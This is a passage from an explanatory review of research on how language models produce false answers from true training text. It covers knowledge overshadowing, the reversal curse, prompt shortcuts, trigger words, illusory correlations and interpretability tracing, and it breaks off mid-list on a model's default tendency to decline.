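Nobody can set ρ for a model that already exists, so Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute in Wikipedia. They compared it with the answers that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They measured how often the things named in the question and the answer appeared in the same articles, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of articles that mention both divided by the number that mention at least one.

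They sorted the questions into five groups by this measure. When the measure was higher, models stated more confidence in their answers and repeated the same answer more consistently. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose internals are open to inspection, every detector did worse as co-occurrence rose. In the highest group, most detectors did barely better than chance.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between the profession and the ACM overrode the information about Adve herself.

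Their own figures make this less clear, because Adve's name is also more closely associated with the ACM (0.0006) than with the Academy (0.0002). Giving more weight to her name might not have helped. The word "elected" and the year distinguish the right answer, but the analysis doesn't measure their effect.

Things that often co-occur are connected, but the connection is not necessarily misleading. Paris and France, for example, appear together constantly, and a model that uses this association will usually be right. Wrong answers with high co-occurrence may also be hard to detect simply because they are close to the right answer. In addition, Wikipedia is only part of these models' training data. The results agree with the synthetic experiments, but showing that an association caused a particular error would require changing the association and retraining the model.

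### A common answer displaces a rare one

In the surname experiments, the model kept its memorised facts about known people. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe cases where a model produces a more common fact in place of a less common one from its training text. They call this knowledge overshadowing.

A training set might place five invented events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, using questions that are identical except for the event. After training, the researchers ask about the Istanbul event and measure how often the model answers "Dubai". They divide this rate by the rate at which it answers "Dubai" when that is correct to get the relative hallucination rate, R. Since the training text states the Istanbul fact correctly, neither missing information nor false text can explain the error.

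The 2024 experiments fine-tuned five models with imbalances from 10:1 to 100:1. These were the relative hallucination rates for event locations, in percent:

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| Phi-2-2.8B | 32.6 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

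The rates were lower for questions about dates and higher for questions containing a negation, where Llama-2-7B reached 83.0% at 100:1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens and fitted a formula to the rates. It has three variables. Relative popularity P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", where only "singer" distinguishes the question from one about a politician, L is 7. The third variable, S, is the size of the model. Varying one at a time gave

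R(P) = α·log(P/P_c), R(L) = β·log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ·log(S/S_c),

where the Greek letters and the quantities with subscripts are fitted constants. Multiplying P by ten therefore always adds the same number of percentage points to R.

The 2024 figures for Llama-2-7B fit the formula closely. The rate rose by 23.2 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A straight line in log P between those two values gives 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, and the measured rates were 59.4% and 67.8%. In the 2025 experiments, constants fitted to the random tokens also predicted the rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%, which would be four points for an actual rate of 50%.

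The formula can't hold at every ratio, because a logarithm has no upper limit. The line for Llama-2-7B would reach 100% at about 1,300:1. At 1:1 it would still give 28%, although neither answer would be more common. Some of the 2024 results on random tokens depart from a logarithmic line well within the tested range. Pythia-1B went from 38.9% at 10:1 to 80.3% at 25:1 and 99.5% at 100:1. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between the first and last of these points would have given 63% at 25:1.

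The effect of model size is the least certain of these findings. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, average rates in the Pythia family stayed between 77% and 79% from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and rose to 82% only at 2.8 billion. Rates differed more between families, such as Llama and Pythia, but these differ in more than size. In the 2025 experiments, rates rose steadily with size, but judging by the 2024 figures, a developer could not expect a smaller model to be much safer.

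### Whether the rare fact was still there

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as over-generalisation, in which the model learns to predict from what the prompts share and neglects the part that differs. Nichani and colleagues' simplified transformer similarly predicted from the relation alone at first. The 2024 experiments support this explanation, because stronger weight decay, which usually helps a network generalise, increased the hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on the model's error for the common statements, which falls as those statements become more numerous and the shared part longer. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the error for rare statements must rise.

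A method for correcting the errors gives more direct evidence. It runs the model once on the full prompt and once with the distinguishing words masked, then favours answers whose probability drops when those words are missing. For example, if masking the words raises Dubai's probability from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers Istanbul's from 0.2 to 0.05, the log probability with the full prompt minus that with the masked prompt is −0.13 for Dubai and 1.39 for Istanbul, so the method picks Istanbul.

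This raised the accuracy of a chat version of Llama-2-7B from 41.4% to 65.0% on dates and from 20.8% to 46.8% on random tokens, without any retraining. So for many of the wrong answers, the model had stored some information about the rare fact, even though its ordinary output did not reflect it. Overshadowing therefore falls between two of the four sources of error, because the model learned a pattern that was too general, which then kept it from producing a fact it had at least partly learned.

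Evidence from natural text is weaker, because nobody can count every wording of a fact in a large corpus. Zhang and colleagues studied OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the corpus and none of female ones. If that count is right, there was no rarer fact to overshadow, so the error looks more like missing information. When asked who was not the physicist known for relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein. The imbalance there was only about 1.6 to 1, so something other than frequency must contribute to that error.

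### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also be trained on a fact often enough, with no competing fact, and still fail to produce it when a question reverses the order in which it was stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". One set of 30 facts always put the name before the description, and another set of 30 always put the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases.

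When the training data put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the question contained the description, but answered the reverse question correctly only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it was right 50.0% of the time on questions in the same order and 0.0% on the reverse. Accuracy on reverse questions did not improve when the researchers varied the training settings and the model, enlarged the dataset, or included other people's facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

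Berglund and colleagues measured the probability the model gave the correct name when prompted with its description, and found no detectable difference from the probability of a random name in the dataset. If the model had stored the name but given it slightly too low a probability to output it, the correct name should still have been more probable than a random one. The result is good evidence that training had not stored the association in the direction the question required.

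The cross-entropy loss suggests why. When a name n comes before a description d, the log probability of the sentence is

log p(n, d) = log p(n) + log p(d | n).

Training raises both terms. Answering the reverse question requires p(n | d), the probability of the name given the description, which appears in neither term. Bayes' rule would link the two directions in a fully consistent set of beliefs, but the loss doesn't force the model's computation from the description to agree with its computation from the name.

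If this is right, the reversal curse should disappear when training includes predictions in the missing direction. Two later experiments are consistent with this. GLM models learn partly by filling in blanks, so they may have to predict a name from the description after it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM reached about 80% accuracy on the reversed version of the name-first facts, while Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

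Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, instead changed the text, training models on each passage both forwards and backwards while keeping names and similar phrases intact. "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" would become "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is Daphne Barrington". This greatly improved performance on reversed questions with the same amount of computation as ordinary training. They point out that more web text alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one direction.

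The reversal curse also disappears when the prompt contains the fact. If the prompt says "A is B", models can infer that B is A. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) found that models trained on facts that put the name first could choose the right name when a question listed the candidates. This is consistent with models storing the association in only one direction, because a name in the prompt lets the model use the association in the direction it learned.

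Finished models show a similar asymmetry, though the evidence is less clean. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got the right answer 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked ten times for the name of each parent's child, and GPT-4 answered correctly at least once for 33% of the parents. Since it had already named all of these parents correctly, the drop is effectively from 100% to 33%. GPT-4's post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry. Outsiders cannot check how often GPT-4's pretraining text put the parent first.

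### How facts arrive, and what late ones do

*How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked a model throughout its training on artificial biographies, whereas the experiments described so far tested models at the end of training. The model first learned the general distribution of attributes. Its performance then plateaued while it formed the attention circuits needed to connect a name with its facts. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, which was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

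False confidence about unfamiliar people emerged at the same time as this knowledge. The two may be connected, because a circuit that retrieves a definite attribute for a familiar name will also receive unfamiliar names, and may produce one for them too unless the network has learned to tell them apart.

Fine-tuning can add facts after pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted real facts by whether a model could already produce them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its errors on questions it had previously answered correctly increased roughly linearly. Stopping training early avoided most of the added errors.

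One plausible explanation is that learning new facts overwrites old ones. Another is that it teaches the model to answer even when nothing it has stored supports the answer. Zucchet and colleagues found evidence for the first, since fine-tuning their model on facts about new people quickly corrupted its memory of the old ones.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found evidence that confabulation also depends on a habit learned in fine-tuning. Their models' answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers given for unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. The models guessed in the same style when those examples had specific answers, and tended to abstain when the researchers changed the answers to "I don't know". Overwriting alone would not explain why the form of the error follows the fine-tuning examples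 so closely, but overwriting and this habit can easily occur together.

This remedy is essentially the refusal training that became less effective in Wang and colleagues' experiments as ρ rose. It depends on the network treating familiar and unfamiliar questions differently, and a strong association makes the two kinds of question look more alike.

### What each design isolates

These experiments all produce false answers from true text, but they differ in what they withhold from the model.

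| Design | Was the right answer in the training text? | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Surname profiles | No, for the strangers | The effect of an association on confidence and refusal |
| Overshadowing | Yes, but outnumbered | Competition between a common and a rare answer |
| Reversal | Yes, in the other order | The effect of the direction of the text |
| New facts in fine-tuning | Yes, for the old facts | The effect of later training on facts already learned |

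Two of the results seem to conflict. At ρ = 0.9, about nine people in ten fit the surname rule, yet the model almost never gave a false answer about the known people who didn't. At a similar imbalance of 10:1, overshadowing produced relative error rates of about 30% to 50% for event locations. One likely reason is repetition. Wang and colleagues described each person in 50 wordings and pretrained the model on the text four times, for 200 exposures per person. In the 2025 overshadowing experiments on ordinary language, the rare fact in each set was a single statement, repeated over 40 passes. The models, tasks and measures also differed, so repetition may not be the whole explanation. An experiment that varied both the imbalance and the number of wordings could show how much repetition a rare fact needs to avoid being overshadowed by a common one.

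## Tests of which wrong patterns trained models follow

Outsiders can rarely count how often a fact or an association appeared in a commercial model's training data, so they have to infer the model's patterns from its answers. They usually change a detail that doesn't affect the correct answer, or state facts in the prompt that conflict with a familiar association. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second method. A user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, the usual choice for short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

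Such tests are most informative when the experimenter can predict which wrong answer a known shortcut should produce, because a random slip can produce many others. The car wash question is a weak test because it has only two options, so every error looks like the shortcut.

### False beliefs and familiar statements

The best-known test for copied falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common false belief. GPT-3, for example, answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. The best model of the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Copying would explain this, since larger models predict their training text, including its myths, more accurately. Larger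 models did better on trivia questions of similar form that didn't involve a popular myth.

Post-training has since reduced these errors. But a current model's score on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public for five years and may be in its training text. A model could have learned those answers and still repeat other myths.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna and colleagues (2023) tested whether models accept a familiar statement regardless of the evidence offered for it. For example, "Paris is in France" is true but doesn't follow from "a bakery in Lyon has closed", so a model asked whether it follows should answer no. The researchers paired conclusions with random premises and found that LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were more likely to accept a conclusion if they rated it as true on its own.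 The researchers call this attestation bias. Missing knowledge can't explain it, because the prompt contained everything the models needed. These models are now old, and the closest test of recent ones is Hu and colleagues' work on scientists, described below.

### Likely words in place of the right ones

A message in which each letter has been moved 13 places along the alphabet has one correct decoding, regardless of how probable the decoded sentence is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51% of such messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

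The researchers then changed one word in each likely sentence to a similarly spelled word that made little sense. One message decoded to "I will not give up even for a monument", but GPT-4 wrote "moment" instead of "monument". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the original, more likely sentence more often than the correct one. This is good evidence that the models follow a specific wrong pattern, because the researchers had predicted which wrong word would appear.

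Bayes' rule describes how a statistical predictor would make this error:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the coded message, and the second how likely the output is as English. If "monument" fits the letters 20 times as well as "moment", but "moment" is 100 times as likely in English, then "moment" is five times as likely overall. If a model had fully learned the cipher, the first factor would be decisive and the second would hardly matter. GPT-4 did much worse with a shift of 10 places, which is rare in text, and its answers were sometimes unrelated to the message. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy.

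How often a task appears in web text also affected accuracy. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which appears in web text about 150 times less often. For lists of numbers, where both directions appear about equally often, accuracy was 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which suggests that the gap for words did not arise simply because sorting backwards is harder.

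McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original questions, but it reappeared when the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with the same letter.

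The model also used more tokens on some rare tasks, even when it was about as accurate as on the common versions. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens for the second letters. A model can therefore still favor the common version of a task when its scores on both versions are nearly equal. Since o1-preview dates from 2024, later reasoning models may have narrowed the gap further. A model that writes and runs a short program to decode the message could avoid the problem altogether.

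### Sentence form as a clue to the subject

Models can also rely on grammar as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense but has a similar sequence of parts of speech. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate that sequence with questions about countries.

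To test this, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own sentence form. They then tested the models with the same form and with a form from another area. They also replaced key words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech. The table gives the share of answers that matched the trained fact.

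| OLMo-2 Instruct | Original words: same form / other form | Antonyms: same form / other form | Random words: same form / other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| 7B | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
| 13B | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.13 / 0.24 |

Sentence form clearly affected the models' answers, which mostly stayed the same when antonyms replaced the original words and changed the meaning. But form wasn't enough on its own, because accuracy fell to 24% or less with random words. The Paris example therefore makes the effect look stronger than it was in the controlled experiment.

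The design also encouraged the models to rely on form. The researchers deliberately used neutral wording, such as "a fundamental association with", so the words didn't indicate whether the question was about a country, a genre or an employer. When the form changed, the question became ambiguous. The experiment shows that models can learn to use form as a cue when little else identifies the question, but it doesn't show that they follow form over a clear meaning.

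Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets. When synonyms replaced the original words, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 on forms they classed as familiar to 0.48 on forms they classed as unfamiliar. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, but stayed at 0.33 for Llama-4-Maverick.

These drops are hard to interpret because the researchers classed a form as familiar for an item if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A model would therefore show a drop if it found some combinations of item and form difficult for any reason. The samples also look small. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the familiar forms are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests as few as eight items. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because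 they could not confirm that those models had trained on the instructions. They tested no reasoning models.

### Words that trigger an answer

A narrower kind of association links particular words in a prompt to a particular answer. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only a link to a paper on the arXiv preprint server, with digits for October 2014 in the address, and asked for a summary. GPT-4o described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous machine learning paper that appeared two months later. It named the same paper when the researchers surrounded a similar link with random tokens, and when they put a similar link after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

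They measure the strength of such an association as

Ψ = log [P(answer | trigger words in the prompt) / P(answer)].

If an answer normally appears in 1% of outputs but in 40% when the trigger is present, Ψ is the natural log of the ratio, ln 40, or about 3.7. To find the trigger, the researchers produce hundreds of variants of the prompt by replacing some of its words, then search for the set of words that most raises the probability of the false answer. They test the result by placing those words in new text and counting how often the same false answer returns.

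When half of the original prompt was kept as the trigger, the false answer returned 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B, averaged over seven kinds of task. The best standard method for finding influential words reached 19.8% and 27.5%. Rates varied a lot between tasks, and Llama's was 86.8% on a task with numerical answers but 29% on biographies. The same wrong number can easily recur by chance if few numbers are plausible, so the biography rate is probably a better indication of how specific the triggers are.

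OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could check whether it contained the associations. For each trigger, they found the documents that contained it and calculated the share that also contained the false answer. This share correlated fairly strongly (0.72) with how often the trigger reproduced the error. They did not change the training text and retrain the model, as researchers did in the experiments with planted surnames, so the result does not establish that the associations caused the errors.

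The link example also helps explain why a model gives one wrong answer rather than another, which the singleton theorem leaves open. The number in the link is an arbitrary label, so a model that had not memorised which paper it belongs to could not work it out. But GPT-4o named a 2014 paper that many documents mention, rather than choosing evenly among that year's papers. The missing fact and the learned association therefore each explain part of the error.

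### Known facts that models fail to use

In a study published in July 2026, Hu and colleagues examined whether a model that answers wrongly had the relevant facts. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search. The first part of their test has 2,925 questions, each about two similar scientists. The question gives a short biography that fits both and a statement that rules one out. In their example, the model chooses between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. A model that relies on the association between relativity and Einstein will choose Einstein.

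The researchers also asked about the decisive fact directly, in one question per scientist. In a separate condition, they put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. The table shows error rates in percent. The last two columns split the names-only results by whether the model answered both direct questions correctly.

| Model and reasoning setting | Names only | Profiles supplied | Both facts right | At least one wrong |
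|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 0.2 | 19.0 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2 | 3.4 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoner | 10.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 37.2 |

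Models made errors less often when they had answered both direct questions about the facts correctly, but these cases still accounted for between 36% and 80% of each model's errors. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, so the share of errors made despite having the facts is probably somewhat lower. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with those of the other models. More reasoning reduced errors greatly for Claude and DeepSeek, slightly for GPT-5.2, and not at all for Gemini.

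The models made almost no errors when the prompt contained the profiles, which shows they could compare two scientists and apply the decisive statement. They failed mainly when they had to recall the fact while processing both names. These errors therefore resemble knowledge overshadowing.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which a prompt activates a correct path and a shortcut path. If the shortcut is at least as confident in its answer as the correct path is, then approximately

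P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ π_s / π_c,

where π_s and π_c are the frequencies of the two paths in pretraining. This is the same weighing as in the cipher example, except that the evidence in the prompt doesn't favour either path. That assumption does most of the work. If it held generally, models would get every question wrong where the shortcut was more frequent, and they got most questions right. The researchers present it as the simplest case, and give a more general version in which the evidence in the prompt counts up to a limit.

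The researchers did not measure these frequencies, but they tested whether models simply choose the more famous name. They scored fame by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at its high setting had an error rate of 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. Models may have learned more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, but they did not measure these associations directly.

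These errors are also hard to detect from uncertainty. Semantic entropy, the repeated-question method from Farquhar and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.528 on a smaller Llama model's answers, barely better than guessing. Many of the errors were confident, so they would not count as confabulations in the narrow sense Farquhar and colleagues use.

The second part of the test has 500 everyday choices like the car wash one, in which the prompt contains the condition that decides the answer. In one, a payroll office scans receipts while a toll agency requires the original for a refund, and the user asks whether to give payroll the original or a copy. The sensible answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model.

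Missing facts are a less likely explanation here, since the models mostly needed to apply what the prompt said. But some expected answers depend on custom. One question is about how to tell a lighting operator who is busy during a live show where to find a spare cable. The expected answer is to send a text cue rather than tap them and speak, but a theatre might reasonably do either. The error rates also don't measure how often these models would fail on equally unusual questions with no tempting association.

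### Correlations that are not there

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mai, Shao and colleagues tested whether models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. They adapted three psychology experiments and ran them on nine models and about 100 people per task.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two groups. The larger group has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the proportion of good deeds is the same in both. A typical statement is that Jasper the squirrel shared his winter nuts with an elderly turtle. Participants then choose which group they want a teammate from. The second task has the same structure, with good and bad news about two companies. Choosing the larger group or company much more than half the time counts as an illusory correlation.

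The third task describes two suggestive coincidences. In one, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices. Participants rate the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". The table gives the results for people and six of the nine models, with the average for all nine.

| | Chose smaller group | Chose smaller company | Average rating of connection |
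|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the difference from people but didn't remove it. In the group task, the models' average was still 20 percentage points below the human figure.

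The comparison assumes that an unbiased participant would choose each group half the time. But someone with no preference between two equal options can always choose the larger one without believing anything false, and the prompt for the group task says that there is no right or wrong answer. There is also a slight statistical reason to prefer the larger group. A standard way to allow for small samples is to add one imaginary good deed and one imaginary bad deed to each group. The estimated share of good deeds is then 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller, so a participant who always picked the higher estimate would never choose the smaller group.

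Sampling one model 100 times also differs from asking 100 people once each. If half the people always break ties one way and half always break them the other way, the result is 50%. A model that always breaks ties the same way would give a result near 0% or 100%. The human figures therefore don't show that any one person is less biased than a model.

Mai and colleagues addressed some of these concerns by running control versions on four of the models. When both groups had the same number of statements, GPT-4o chose the originally smaller group 37% of the time, compared with 5% in the original version. Most of its preference for the larger group therefore came from the number of statements, though some seems to have come from labels or other details. In the investment task, GPT-5.2 chose the originally smaller company 43% of the time in both versions, so there is no sign that the number of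 statements affected its choice.

In another version, the larger group had a lower proportion of good deeds, 16 out of 24 (67%) compared with 9 out of 13 (69%). Models still usually chose the larger group. This is better evidence of a wrong pattern, because the proportions now favoured the smaller group. But the difference was so small that someone cautious about small samples could still prefer the larger group. When the groups were equal in size and the proportions further apart, models mostly chose the group with the higher proportion.

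For the coincidences, the choice of 4 as the correct rating is also debatable, because competing builders who meet shortly before they all raise their prices give some reason to suspect collusion. People also gave an average rating above 4. The controls are more informative. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, 6.24 for the original coincidences and 6.98 when records showed a direct connection. It distinguished all three cases, but rated suggestive timing almost as highly as direct evidence.

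The researchers also looked for the source of these choices inside three of the smaller models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret, and compared activations with and without a reminder to consider proportions or alternative explanations. Shifting the activations towards the reminder's pattern raised the share of choices for the smaller group from 17% to 35% in Llama and from 11% to 32% in Gemma. For the coincidences, it lowered Gemma's average rating from 5.12 to 4.04. The features can therefore influence the answers. However, the reminder for the group task explained how to calculate proportions, so the changes may reflect added instructions rather than the original cause of the preference.

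### Altered arithmetic problems

Another group of tests alters problems that models can already solve. The best known is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turns school arithmetic problems into templates and changes the names and numbers. Accuracy usually fell when the numbers changed, and often fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

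The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from training rather than reasoning. Changing 44 to 47 should make no difference to a model that has learned the structure of the problem, but only if the model never makes mistakes in carrying out its method. A model that uses the right method and completes each step correctly 98% of the time will solve 92% of four-step problems and 85% of eight-step problems. Larger numbers or longer text can also lower accuracy by making each step less reliable.

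Small drops may also be due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Flawed problems can also lower scores. New numbers can turn a sensible problem into one with a fractional number of children, and a reader may assume that a remark about small kiwis matters, perhaps because Oliver wouldn't keep them.

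The specific errors help separate these explanations. Arithmetic slips should produce many different totals, whereas a model that has learned to use every number in a problem should often answer 185. The kiwi errors therefore suggest a real shortcut, though a reader who thought the remark was relevant would make the same errors. Stating in the problem that Oliver kept all the kiwis would distinguish the shortcut from that misreading. A modest drop in accuracy when the numbers are changed is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. All these results come from 2024 models, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current models.

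### Several rules behind the same answers

A controlled change to a prompt can show that a cue affects a model's answer, but not how. For example, if a model recommends walking to a car wash 50 metres away and driving to one five kilometres away, it may have used only the distance. It may also have represented that the car has to come along but given this too little weight, or interpreted the trip as having another purpose, such as buying a voucher.

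Telling the model that the car is dirty and needs washing would test the last explanation. If it still recommended walking, the first two explanations would remain, and both would predict the same answer whenever distance was decisive. More prompts could rule out particular versions of each, but for any finite set of prompts, different rules can give identical answers. This is the same underspecification that arises when a network learns from data.

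Mai and colleagues sorted the reasons that models wrote for their choices and found that 48% of Llama's explanations in the group task appealed to a general impression. These explanations don't reliably show how the models chose, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice.

Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural. They could not observe the training text or the weight that the models gave to each path, so they do not claim that an imbalance in the training text was the only cause of any particular error.

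## Evidence from inside the network

Two rules can give the same answer through different intermediate steps. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or by using a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found evidence that a model used both the underlying structure and a shortcut to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt activated features for Texas, although it doesn't contain the word, and these features raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But features for Dallas also raised the probability of "Austin" directly, without going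 through the features for Texas.

This experiment counts against Hicks, Humphries and Slater's view that there is little reason to connect a chatbot's outputs with internal representations. Changing what the network represented changed its answer to the one the new representation implied.

### Finding features and testing them

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons add the results of further computation. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders or similar networks to write the activations approximately as a sum of features:

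x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the direction that represents one feature, and each a is that feature's strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero.

Researchers label a feature after reading the texts that activate it most. To test the label, they replace x with x + αd while the model is running. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If a feature represents unfamiliar names, amplifying it should make the model treat a famous name as unfamiliar.

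As with the edited Othello boards, such interventions can show that a network uses a piece of information. But a large α can push the activations into a range that never occurs in normal use. One feature can also affect many later computations, so the answer may change for a reason other than the one the researchers expected.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features and traced which features influenced which on a given prompt. They tested the traces by intervening in the original model. The traces omit everything the features fail to reproduce, and they don't explain how attention selects the information it copies. The researchers found the traces satisfactory for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The examples therefore show that a mechanism operated on particular prompts, but not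 how often the model uses it.

### A default tendency to decline

One of these examples concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to the following steps:

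1. Features that respond to the chat format activate "can't answer" features. The model therefore starts every conversation with a tendency to decline.
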